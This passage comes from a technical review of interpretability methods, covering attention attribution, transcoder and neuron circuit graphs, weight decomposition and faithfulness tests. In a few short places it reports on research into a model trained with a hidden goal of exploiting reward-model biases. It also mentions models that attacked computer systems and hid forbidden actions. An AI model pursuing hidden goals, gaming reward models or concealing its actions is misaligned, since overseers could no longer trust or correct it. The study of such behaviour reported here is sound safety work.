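where a(s) and a(t) are the activations of the source and target features, v(s) and v(t) are their decoder vectors, W is the head's fixed matrix and A is its attention weight between the two positions. Suppose the activations are 2 and 1. A head with a dot product of 0.5 and an attention weight of 0.9 has a loading of 0.9, while a head with a dot product of 1 and an attention weight of 0.1 has a loading of 0.2. The researcher would look at the feature pairs of the first head.

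### Induction, multiple choice and bananas

For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, a small set of heads carried the edges from the first "Sally" to the prediction. Their feature pairs suggest that they respond to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Kamath and colleagues then found that other heads had marked "Sally" as an aunt's name by moving that information from the "Aunt" token. These heads' attention scores came mostly from "first name" features on the query side paired with features for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr." on the key side.

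To test this, the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", but only from the calculation of attention scores in the selected heads, so any effect had to come from where those heads attended. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead. They had to change about 3% to 10% of all heads to get this result. When they froze the attention of the remaining heads, they needed fewer than half as many, presumably because later heads would otherwise have compensated.

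On the multiple-choice question, the important heads paired "correct answer" features on the key side with a query-side feature for being about to answer such a question. The constant bias on the query side also favoured correct answers, so these heads seem to attend to them somewhat in any context. Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "correct answer" features on option B, and in further runs also added them to A or C. The model's answer changed, which they take as confirmation of this mechanism.

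This explains how the model found the option it had marked as correct, but only partly explains how it selected which option to mark. The "correct answer" features seemed to depend on features for 1945 and for the end of the war, but error nodes obscured the connection between them.

The LessWrong post *"Correct Answer Features" Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities* points out that the mechanism can't work for every prompt. If the options come before the question, the model processes them before seeing the question, so it can't mark one as correct. In Llama 3 models, the heads with the largest direct effects on the answer suggested a similar mechanism whether the question or the options came first. This is a reason to doubt that correct-answer features are the main mechanism in Llama, although a list of heads with direct effects could miss earlier steps. It doesn't undermine the interventions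 on Haiku.

In another case, assigning edges to heads helped explain why Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both graphs, features on "banana" fed into features that marked the statement as correct or incorrect, but the features on "banana" didn't make clear why the results differed. The edges ran through different heads in the two graphs. One group of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another does so when it doesn't. The pair of "banana" and "yellow" features raises the first group's attention scores and lowers the second's. Replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model first worked out the right answer and then compared it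 with the one in the prompt.

### From a score to an attention weight

QK attribution explains the attention score, but the attention weight also depends on the scores at other positions. A head turns scores into weights with the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. The score of 2.3 in the example gives a weight of 0.91 if the only other position scores 0, but 0.05 if it scores 5.3.

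The largest term can have no effect on the attention weight. Suppose the first key feature has an activation of 3 at every position. Its terms then add 3.3 to every score, which leaves the weights unchanged because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The only term that affects the weight is the −1, which makes the head attend less to this position. Kamath and colleagues can list the terms for all positions, including the negative ones, but they have to look for important competition between positions by hand.

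ACC++, the tracing method in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, analyzes the attention weight directly. It takes the matrix that combines the two residual streams into an attention score and splits it into pairs of directions, one for the query and one for the key. A candidate signal is what one earlier component wrote along one of these directions. ACC++ uses integrated gradients to estimate how much each signal raises the attention weight, then removes the strongest signals until the weight falls below a threshold. It repeats this for the heads that wrote those signals. The method needs one forward pass and no dictionary or counterfactual prompt.

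ACC++'s predecessor used a linear approximation that ignored softmax. For indirect object identification in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, its graphs averaged 7,086 edges, compared with 215 for ACC++. Handling softmax properly explains only part of the reduction, because ACC++ also defines its signals more narrowly.

Without a dictionary, there is less reason to expect each signal to have a clear meaning. One language model wrote a description of each signal, and another judged whether the description fitted new examples. By this test, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small and 31% in Gemma 2. The test was lenient, because a description passed if the judge accepted it significantly more often for the signal's strongest examples than for random ones.

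### Too many pairs and heads with several jobs

The number of feature pairs grows with the square of the number of active features. If 100 features are active at each position, a single attention score has 10,000 terms, and a prompt of 1,000 tokens has about 500,000 pairs of positions for every head. Researchers can use head loadings to choose which of these to examine, but they still have to interpret the feature pairs themselves.

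Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, avoid this by examining one property at a time. They pair queries with keys that match them on the property and with keys that don't, then average the products of the query and key entries in each group. The difference between the averages isolates the directions through which the property affects the score. Researchers can then calculate how much of a score the chosen properties explain and how much is left over, but they have to think of the properties in advance. When Lee and colleagues trained small heads to match items on two known properties, the method recovered both as long as the head had enough dimensions to keep them apart.

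A single head may also be the wrong unit to explain. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, trained multi-token transcoders on an 18-layer model and compared them with a version in which only one head could move each feature. The restricted version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. They took this as evidence that the model spreads single attention behaviours over several heads. If so, the feature pairs of any one head could be misleading. The evidence is indirect, though, and Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, still suspect that this happens but say they have no confirmed example in a real language model.

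Luger and colleagues found a head in Haiku with several functions. Earlier work had shown that it helps compute the width of a line of text, but it also joins the pieces of split words and years. The model processes 1776 as "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second piece to the first. Based on its feature pairs, it seemed to do this for every year from 1000 to 1999. But when they tested each year, the head attended strongly only up to 1986, so correct attributions for individual prompts had led to a wrong general rule.

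The head that selects multiple-choice answers had no multiple-choice questions among its most strongly activating examples. In other texts, such as dialogues and sentiment classification, it seemed to find whatever content the model had marked as relevant and was about to repeat. "Answer selection" describes what the head did on one prompt but is too narrow for the head in general.

### Making attention sparse or replacing it

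Changing the model can reduce the number of heads and positions to explain. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) continued training GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo with a gate on every attention connection. Training closed as many gates as possible while keeping prediction loss near its original value. Afterwards, GPT-2 used 0.22% of its connections and OLMo 0.44%, with slightly higher losses (3.50 compared with 3.48 for GPT-2).

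They then trained cross-layer transcoders on the original and the sparse GPT-2 and compared ten attribution graphs. Accounting for 90% of an edge required 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions in the sparse model. Assigning a graph's edges to heads took minutes instead of hours. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model carried 80% of the influence from the "large" features to the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original. The keys of these five heads depended on features for both "large" and "opposite".

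These graphs explain the sparse model, which may not work the way the original did. The two models predict text about equally well, as their similar loss shows, but the reduction from forty heads to five suggests that training rearranged the computation. Sparse attention is therefore more useful to someone who can deploy the sparse model than to someone who has to explain an existing one.

The alternative is to leave the model unchanged and train a substitute for its attention layers, as transcoders do for MLPs. Jermyn and colleagues tried this with a wide layer of many simple heads and found some interpretable ones, but couldn't get the layer to train well. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, had more success with Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention). Lorsa has thousands of heads that each write along a single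 direction, and only a few are active at a time. Many of its parameters can end up unused, but *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) reports that this happens much less when training starts from directions the original heads use.

OpenMOSS, the group behind Lorsa, has combined it with transcoders to produce graphs in which attention has its own nodes. Neuronpedia can now generate these graphs for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3, according to *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026). Selecting an attention node shows the query and key feature pairs that contributed most to its score, so the reader can see why it attended where it did without leaving the graph.

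In Lorsa, as in multi-token transcoders and SAEs on attention outputs, each unit writes in only one direction. The drawback, Luger and colleagues point out, is that a behaviour that can copy many different things, such as induction, gets split into many units. The calculation that determines where a Lorsa unit attends also remains hard to interpret, because it still involves many directions at once.

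## How well do attribution graphs match the model they describe?

An attribution graph describes a local replacement model, which is built to match the original model on the prompt. The two could still reach the answer in different ways, so Ameisen and colleagues ran the replacement model without its corrections, measured how much of each graph depends on error nodes, and changed features in the original model to see whether the effects matched the graph.

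### The two baselines

They compared cross-layer transcoders with two simpler choices of node: per-layer transcoders, each of which imitates a single MLP, and the model's own neurons, with every activation below a threshold set to zero. Thresholding leaves fewer active neurons and makes them easier to interpret, because a neuron's strongest activations tend to have a clearer meaning than its weak ones. To compare graphs, they chose a threshold at which the neurons' automated interpretability scores were about the same as those of the features in their smallest dictionaries.

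Cross-layer transcoders did better than per-layer ones on reconstruction error, sparsity and two automated measures of interpretability. Both did much better than neurons. But a cross-layer transcoder has more parameters than a set of per-layer transcoders with the same number of features, because each feature needs a decoder vector for every later layer. In an 18-layer model, it has roughly nine times as many decoder parameters. Ameisen and colleagues found that, with the same training compute, cross-layer transcoders were better on some measures and about equal on others.

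With the largest dictionary for each model, the average reconstruction error was about 11.5% on the 18-layer model and 21.7% on Claude 3.5 Haiku, even though the Haiku dictionary had three times as many features. Most of the well-known case studies concern Haiku, but the graph scores below come from the 18-layer model. Haiku's graphs may well depend more on error nodes than the 18-layer model's graphs do.

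### Does the substitute give the same answer?

When the largest cross-layer transcoder replaced all the MLPs in the 18-layer model, without corrections, the resulting model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. Larger dictionaries did better on this test, and cross-layer transcoders did better than per-layer ones.

Ameisen and colleagues drew the prompts at random from a public dataset, but kept only those where the original model predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence. This filter removes easy tokens, which the substitute would probably get right, and the original's mistakes, which the substitute might fail to copy. The figure for unfiltered text could therefore be higher or lower than 50%.

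The test is demanding because an error in any layer can change the answer. A low score doesn't directly count against the graphs, since they include the corrections that the test leaves out, but it does show that the graphs depend heavily on those corrections.

### Scores for whole graphs

The exact figures comparing cross-layer and per-layer transcoders come from single prompts. On one prompt, cross-layer transcoders had a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80, compared with 0.37 and 0.78 for per-layer transcoders. On another, the path length was 2.3 for cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 for per-layer ones. Ameisen and colleagues also plotted averages over 260 prompts, in which switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders improved the graph scores more than any other change. Adding features also helped a lot, but with diminishing returns.

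Good scores mean that features, not error nodes, supply most of the influence in the graph, but they don't show that the features respond to the same things as the original MLPs. Suppose an MLP computes ReLU(x₁), and x₁ and x₂ are equal throughout the training text. A transcoder that computes ReLU(x₂) would have no reconstruction error on that text, so its error nodes would all be zero. But setting a positive x₁ to zero would change the MLP's output without changing the transcoder's. The difference would appear only under an intervention like this or on a prompt where x₁ and x₂ differ.

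### Changing features in the original model

For 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed each active feature one at a time and measured how far the model's predictions shifted. A feature's influence on the output, which counts routes of any length, predicted the size of the shift better than its direct edge to the output did, and the direct edge predicted it better than the feature's activation. The longer routes in the graph therefore contain information about which features affect the model's predictions.

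They also measured how much each removal changed the activations of later features. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence in the graph was 0.72, averaged over 20 prompts. Few pairs of features had a strong influence and no effect, or a weak influence and a large effect. However, influence has no sign, so this comparison covers only the sizes of the effects and would miss cases where a feature suppresses another one that it should activate.

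The intervention method also made some of these effects almost certain. A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, so the experimenter must choose how many to change. Ameisen and colleagues calculate what the MLP outputs would be with the feature's contribution changed, hold the outputs at those values up to a chosen layer, and let the model run normally after that. They also keep the attention weights fixed.

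Suppose feature A activates feature B through an edge with a weight of 1.2. Removing A removes the vectors used to calculate that weight, so the input to B falls by about 1.2. This would happen even if B corresponded to nothing in the model, because B's encoder vector belongs to the transcoder.

The effect on C is less certain because the original model has no feature B. It has only an MLP that the transcoder imitates, and that MLP may or may not respond by writing less of what activates C. A fall in C is therefore better evidence about the model than a fall in B, which follows mostly from arithmetic. In the test that gave the correlation of 0.72, each patch covered three layers, starting with the removed feature's own. That correlation therefore combines effects that were nearly guaranteed with others that might not have appeared.

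Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) apply the method to Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They treat changes in the model's output as the most important evidence because the method doesn't guarantee those changes. They label and group the features before measuring the effects, so they can't adjust the groups to fit the results.

For the problem 36 + 59, the attribution graph correctly predicted which digit of the answer would change when features were reversed, but not always what it would change to. In the graph, one path computes the last digit and others estimate the size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the features for a number ending in 6, the last-digit path weakened and the size estimates stayed mostly intact. Haiku then answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had computed the last digit from 9 + 9. By the same logic, reversing the features for a number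 ending in 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Haiku answered 91.

Most of the interventions in these case studies test only broad predictions. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed a whole group of features, tried several ranges of layers and used the range with the largest effect. They then checked whether other features and the output moved in the expected direction. This test is easier to pass than one that requires predicting the size of each effect at a layer chosen in advance.

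### Comparing the two models' responses

A stricter test is to make the same change in the local replacement model and the original model, then compare the effects on later layers. Ameisen and colleagues did this by changing a feature, adding a feature's encoder vector to the residual stream, or adding a random vector. For each model and each later layer, they subtracted the activations without the change from those with it, which gave a vector for that model's response.

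One layer later, the cosine similarity between the two responses was around 0.8 (it is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular), though it varied between about 0.6 and 0.8 with the layer and the kind of change. The squared error was around 0.4 of the size of the response. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.8 would give the same error (2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4), so these numbers are consistent with responses of about the right size but somewhat the wrong direction.

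The errors then compound from layer to layer. The direction of the predicted change gradually becomes less accurate, and its size can become very wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen rescaling factors are the cause. The original model rescales the residual stream before each layer, which limits how much a change can grow, but the local replacement model keeps the scale from before the change.

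The test also ranks dictionaries differently from the graph scores. Larger dictionaries had better graph scores, but their responses to changes were slightly less faithful in direction and had larger errors in size. Per-layer transcoders did much worse than cross-layer ones on the replacement score, but their cosine similarities were about the same. Their squared error was lower after one layer, although in the largest dictionaries it then grew slightly faster. Reducing the role of error nodes therefore doesn't necessarily bring the graph's mechanism closer to the model's.

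Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that these results seem to conflict with their many successful interventions. The apparent conflict may arise partly because the interventions test less. A graph can correctly show that one group of features supports a given answer and still poorly predict the exact activations ten layers later.

### Steps the graph skips

The cross-layer design itself is one cause of unfaithfulness. Suppose a model copies a piece of information in layer 1, amplifies it in layer 2 and amplifies it again in layer 3. A cross-layer feature in layer 1 can write all three contributions directly. The graph then has one node instead of three, but it predicts that layer 3's contribution would survive a disruption to layer 2, which might not be true of the model.

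The loop between Copenhagen and Denmark features, which appears only in the per-layer graph, may be an example of this. But a long chain in a per-layer graph breaks if the dictionary lacks a feature for just one of its steps, and the researcher then can't trace the path any further back.

### Error nodes and inactive features

Any path that reaches an error node ends there. In one example, someone scrambled the letters and capitals in a request for a macro that searches for passwords, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had activated the refusal features. The transcoder had presumably seen little text like this in training. This limits the graphs' use in safety research, where unusual prompts are often the ones that most need explaining.

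A graph also contains only active features, although a feature can matter because something kept it inactive. Haiku's "can't answer" features are active by default, but features for familiar people suppress them. Haiku correctly names Michael Jordan's sport partly because the "can't answer" features are off, yet the graph has no nodes for them. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing that prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin. This works if the researcher can think of a suitable second prompt. Searching tens of millions of inactive features without one is much harder.

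Even an accurate graph can mislead if the labels on its nodes are wrong. Few topics allow as complete a check of the labels as addition, where Ameisen and colleagues could test every feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. They found many mistakes in the labels they had based on ordinary text. One feature that had seemed to represent sums ending in 5 actually represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

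### How often the graphs were useful

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is a rough judgement by the method's developers, who give no criterion for "satisfying", and it would presumably change with different prompts. They also describe their published examples as a biased sample of successes and say that each captures only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

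The successes can be quite specific, though. Given a first line ending in "grab it", Haiku completed the rhyming couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". In the graph, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before Haiku had written the second line. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features and added one for "green", which changed the final word only when they did it at the line break. This is better evidence for the graph than an intervention that works at any token. The researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined, either because Haiku doesn't always plan ahead or because the dictionary lacked the right features.

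They also studied a model that other researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal of exploiting biases in the reward models used to score its answers. One supposed bias was a preference for poems followed by a verse about the poem itself. Suppressing the features for these biases lowered the probability of such a verse from about 48% to 12%. When the model recommended chocolate as a soup ingredient, the graph linked the answer mainly to other features, which suggests that training had also created a separate tendency to recommend chocolate.

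### Replications on open models

Other groups have since built similar graphs for models that anyone can download. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders for GPT-2 and the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. They report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95, well above the 0.61 and 0.80 in the earlier example.

But Draye and colleagues' transcoders left about 20% to 30% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained, which is probably worse than the 11.5% error on the 18-layer model. If so, the higher graph scores must come from differences in the models or the prompts, and scores from different studies shouldn't be used to rank dictionaries. Draye and colleagues also tried training directly for a high replacement score, but the results were unstable and noisy.

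In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) extended the method to the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, which accepts images as well as text. They gave it a picture of Mars with the words "This is the planet", suppressed the visual features for Mars and activated features from a graph for a picture of Earth. The later features and the output changed to ones related to Earth.

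However, Yang and colleagues ran all their interventions on a model whose MLPs they had replaced with transcoders, and judged the results by inspection. The experiments show that the graphs can predict how this substitute model behaves, but they don't show whether the original model would respond the same way. Yang and colleagues also often found many near-duplicate visual features in one graph, which they attribute partly to using per-layer transcoders. Computing a graph took 20 minutes on one GPU, but collecting the examples needed to interpret its roughly 1,000 features took 20 GPU-hours.

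### Graphs for an image generator

The most careful comparison with simpler methods comes from image generation. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) built graphs for FLUX.1, a transformer that turns random noise into a picture over several steps. Its early layers process text and image separately and exchange information through attention. Mazur and colleagues trained per-layer transcoders for 16 of these layers and did not explain the later ones, including 38 that process text and image together.

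Each graph explains only the input to one feature at one step. Graphs of how the model processes text are considerably more complete than graphs of how it builds the image. For features on the image side, other features accounted for 46% of that input after pruning and error nodes for 30%. For features on the text side, features accounted for 84%.

The graphs showed influence shifting from the text to the image, with the text's share falling from 89.9% to 5.4% over four steps. An intervention supported this. Suppressing the text features for a cat in the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of pictures, while suppressing them in the last two steps never removed it. The graphs thus reproduced the finding of earlier studies that such models rely on the text mainly in the early steps.

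Mazur and colleagues then tested whether a graph is a better guide to which features to change. FLUX.1 tends to give objects their usual colours, so "a white stop sign" often comes out red. Suppressing a feature for red helps somewhat. The researchers suppressed three more features as well, varying only how they chose those three. An annotator judged 240 pictures per method without knowing which method had been used.

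| Features suppressed | Requested colour (%) | Object destroyed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2 | 0.8 |
| Red feature only | 56.2 | 0.0 |
| Plus the three most active on the prompt | 64.2 | 0.4 |
| Plus the three that differ most from a neutral prompt | 23.3 | 75.8 |
| Plus the three most often active with the red feature | 76.7 | 21.7 |
| Plus three chosen from the graph | 82.1 | 13.8 |

The graph outperformed the best simple method by 5.4 percentage points, but the difference was not statistically significant. Using the graph also destroyed the object less often. The graph's lead was larger on two other image generators, on prompts where they showed the same bias (81.9% to 62.7% on one and 65.7% to 41.4% on the other), although a vision-language model was the only judge. The graph seems to contain useful information beyond which features tend to be active together, but most of the improvement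 on the main model did not require it.

Their graphs can also explain an inactive feature, because they account for the input to its ReLU even when that input is negative. Using a graph for a cat feature, they found a text feature that is active on the word "dog" and suppresses cats. Reversing this feature alone never turned a dog into a cat, and suppressing the dog features alone did so in 1 of 36 pictures. Doing both turned the dog into a cat in 36.1% of pictures. The intervention strengths differed between these experiments, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the suppressing feature, but it shows that negative edges can be worth following.

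### Why full accounts lost priority

Two leading groups in this field have since moved away from trying to explain everything a model does. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on practical problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, where the team that developed attribution graphs had long aimed to understand models completely by breaking them into interpretable parts.

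Lindsey attributes the change partly to the growing needs of current safety work. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so what they write may reveal less about why they act as they do. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know why. The team now favours research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including work on monitoring a model's internal activity as well as what it writes.

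## Should the nodes be learned features, neurons or pieces of the weights?

Transcoders take a lot of computation to train, and they leave errors the graph can't explain. So researchers have also built graphs from the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), from the model's neurons, from pieces of its weight matrices, and from features that cover only what fine-tuning changed.

### Autoencoder features and their error nodes

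Before transcoder graphs existed, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M. Each activation vector is a sum of features plus an error vector. A node is one feature or one whole error vector at a given token.

Without transcoders, an edge that crosses an MLP runs through many nonlinear neurons and has no fixed weight, so Marks and colleagues estimate it from gradients:

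edge(u → d) = (∂m/∂d) × (∂d/∂u) × (u′ − u)

Here m is the metric, and u and u′ are the source's activations on the original and counterfactual prompts. Suppose u′ is 2 less than u, d changes by 0.5 for each unit of u, and m changes by 3 for each unit of d. The edge weight is then 3 × 0.5 × (−2) = −3. For an edge between the residual streams of neighbouring layers, they subtract the influence that passes through the attention and MLP nodes in between, because those paths have their own edges.

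Marks and colleagues tested the method on subject-verb agreement, where the model has to continue "The parents" with "are" instead of "is". In the feature graph, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the behaviour, whereas about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half of it. The comparison is biased towards features, though, because a single error node can contain a whole vector of unexplained activity. Marks and colleagues acknowledge this and found that removing the residual stream's error nodes severely disrupted the model.

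The circuits people interpret are also smaller than the ones that score well. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that the circuits Marks and colleagues interpreted have a faithfulness of 0.21, where 1 matches the full model and 0 is no better than ablating every node. The figure comes from an 86-node circuit for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", whose next verb must agree with "athlete". Some of its features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, and others detect the clause between the subject and its verb and help carry that information past it. This account of how the model could do the task is sensible, but it covers only about a fifth of the behaviour.

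### Neurons without a dictionary

Neurons are much better nodes than that comparison suggests. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) closes most of the gap with two changes.

Studies differ in what they count as a neuron. Earlier comparisons used the entries of the vector that an MLP writes to the residual stream, while Arora and colleagues used the activations inside the MLP, just after the nonlinear function. That function acts on each activation separately, which encourages single neurons to become meaningful during training. No similar pressure applies to the individual entries of the output vector. In Llama 3.1 8B, circuits of inner activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output entries.

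The second change was to replace integrated gradients with RelP, a form of relevance propagation that needs only one backward pass. RelP freezes the attention weights, the rescaling factors and the nonlinear part of each neuron at their values on the prompt, then multiplies activations by gradients. Each neuron in Llama multiplies two inputs together, which leads to the same double counting as an AND. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.9 × g × u, where RelP has frozen the 0.9, and g = 2 and u = 3. The activation is 5.4, but multiplying each input by its gradient credits 5.4 to g and another 5.4 to u. RelP halves both credits so that they add up to 5.4.

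With both changes, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness on subject-verb agreement, so a circuit needed about as few neurons as SAE features. The task is narrow, with four sentence patterns and a choice between two verb forms. Ablating MLP neurons also leaves the attention heads running, so the circuit doesn't have to explain them.

A circuit with few nodes can still have many edges. Arora and colleagues weight an edge by multiplying the target's score by the share of the target's activation that comes directly from the source. If the source supplies 2 of the target's activation of 5, and the target's score is 1.5, the edge's weight is 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6. Starting from the 1,000 top-ranked neurons, they needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness, which is too many for anyone to read without simplifying the graph further.

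They also repeated the transcoder study about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph contained 257 neurons. They picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of any group except "state" changed the most likely answer. Rescaling a single "say a capital" neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state on most of their 50 questions. Because they chose the 23 neurons for their descriptions, the result shows that some steps of the computation are visible in single neurons, but it provides little evidence about the other 234.

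The result also affects how to interpret the comparison by Ameisen and colleagues, in which transcoders clearly beat thresholded neurons. Arora and colleagues argue that this comparison lacks a test of the same gradient-based tracing on ordinary neurons.

### Grouping and describing neurons automatically

Picking and sorting neurons by hand isn't practical for many prompts, so the same researchers automated it. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds a neuron graph, groups the neurons and writes a description of each group.

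Researchers usually interpret a neuron from the text around the tokens where it is most active. In Llama, however, the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain a neuron's activation only in the first three layers. ADAG therefore records, for each neuron on each prompt, how much every earlier token contributed to its activation and how much the neuron contributed to each of the top output logits.

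ADAG groups neurons whose lists are similar. It sets negative similarities to zero, then takes the harmonic mean of the two values. Suppose two neurons respond to the same words, with a similarity of 0.8, but push the output in opposite directions, with a similarity of −0.5. An ordinary average would be 0.15, but ADAG's score is 0, which helps it avoid grouping neurons whose effects would cancel out.

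One language model then proposes descriptions, and another tries to predict the lists from a description alone. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. On eight groups that people had made for the Dallas question, the automatic descriptions scored 0.77 for inputs and an expert's scored 0.78. For outputs, the scores were 0.81 and 0.65. But the comparison favours ADAG, because it used the best of 20 attempts, chosen by this same score.

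ADAG then analysed all the questions about capitals without human labels. Switching off a group it had labelled "Dallas Texas" reduced the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Switching off most other groups had little effect on the top answers, perhaps because each of the 64 groups accounts for only a small part of the computation. On prompts that sometimes led Llama to give harmful medical advice, ADAG also found groups whose activations could be changed to make such answers more or less common. Some of these changes also made more of the answers incoherent.

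### Pieces of the weight matrices

A transcoder imitates an MLP with functions that the model doesn't contain. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, instead split up the weights themselves. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ Σ u(c) v(c)ᵀ

Each piece c responds to one direction in its input, v(c), and writes along one direction, u(c). A small remainder makes the sum exact.

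There are infinitely many ways to split a matrix like this. VPD looks for a split in which only a few pieces matter at each token and the rest can be switched off, fully or partly and in any combination, without changing the output. Suppose one piece adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so VPD has to count both as important. Testing every combination would be impossible, so training includes a search for the combinations that change the output most.

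Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 of the 38,912 available pieces were in use, and an average of 205 mattered at each token. When the researchers varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed at 6,500 to 7,000. Transcoders used nearly all the extra capacity they were given, largely by splitting existing features into narrower ones. VPD also handles attention and MLPs the same way, and many of its attention pieces span several heads.

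VPD reproduced the model's predictions better than transcoders did for a given number of active units. However, VPD trains on the model's output, while transcoders usually train on each layer's activations. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained both on the same objectives, VPD no longer did better in every comparison.

In a VPD graph, a node is one piece of the weights at one token. An edge's value is the source's activation times its importance (a number from 0 to 1) times the gradient of the target. Gradients through all other pieces are blocked so that only direct effects count. For "The princess lost", which the model continues with "her", the graph has 150 nodes and two main paths. One path carries the princess's gender from "princess" to "lost". The other detects the verb "lost" and promotes a pronoun. Removing the piece with the largest contribution to "her" changed the model's top prediction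 to "his".

They also searched for a smaller graph, requiring only that it give the right answer when every other piece is removed. It has six nodes, which are almost exactly the strongest ones on the two main paths. The full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586, and the table shows the probability for both graphs.

| Treatment of pieces outside the graph | 150 nodes | 6 nodes |
|---|---|---|
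| All removed | 1.000 | 0.895 |
| Kept at random strengths | 0.999 | 0.969 |
| Kept at strengths chosen to do damage | 0.443 | below 0.0005 |

The six nodes alone produce "her" with more confidence than the full model does, but they leave out the pieces that suppress competing predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect much of the circuit literature has this problem, because researchers usually test a circuit by removing everything else in one fixed way.

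The adversarial test is severe, and their own decomposition passes it only when the search for damaging combinations is short. The divergence from the original model was 0.8 after 20 search steps but 25 after 160. They don't think complete robustness is desirable, so it is unclear how strong an attack a good explanation should survive.

Bushnaq and colleagues also distinguish between explaining an attribution graph and explaining the computation itself. A gradient-based edge reduces a nonlinear interaction to one number, which holds only for the prompt on which it was measured. The graph therefore records how much one node influenced another, but not the function that turned one activation into the other. It can't compute an output by itself, because finding the edge weights for a new prompt requires running the original model again. VPD graphs have the same limitation, although the pieces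 themselves can be run on any prompt because together they make up the model's weights.

### Features for what fine-tuning changed

Sometimes the question is only how two versions of a model differ. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, compared models before and after training to reason at length. They kept the base model's MLP in each layer and trained a transcoder T to supply what was missing:

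fine-tuned MLP(x) ≈ base MLP(x) + T(x)

Every feature of T therefore represents part of the difference, which was much simpler than the whole computation. The adapters had 0.1 to 10 active features per token, compared with 20 to 200 for typical transcoders. In a 7-billion-parameter model, using the base MLPs alone changed the most likely next token 28.5% of the time. Adding an adapter reduced this to 9.2% to 13.6%.

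The features are the nodes of the graph, and the edges run through the base model's parameters. The graph is small partly because the edges contain all the computation the base model already did, unlabeled. The nodes also don't represent changes to attention, because the attention layers are taken directly from the fine-tuned model.

Hu and colleagues used these graphs to trace reasoning models' use of words such as "wait" to about 5,600 features, or 2.5% of the total. Removing those features from the adapter shortened the answers by more than half without reducing accuracy on three of four benchmarks. Suppressing the same features in the real fine-tuned model also shortened its answers, with a slight loss of accuracy, which shows that the features affect the original model as well as the substitute.

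### Do learned features match the model's variables?

The MIB benchmark of Mueller and colleagues has one track for circuits and another for causal variables. A causal variable is a quantity that the model is supposed to compute on the way to its answer, such as whether to carry a one in an addition. Each method has to find the part of a hidden vector that holds the variable. The tester then replaces that part with its value from a counterfactual prompt and checks whether the answer changes as it should if the part holds the variable.

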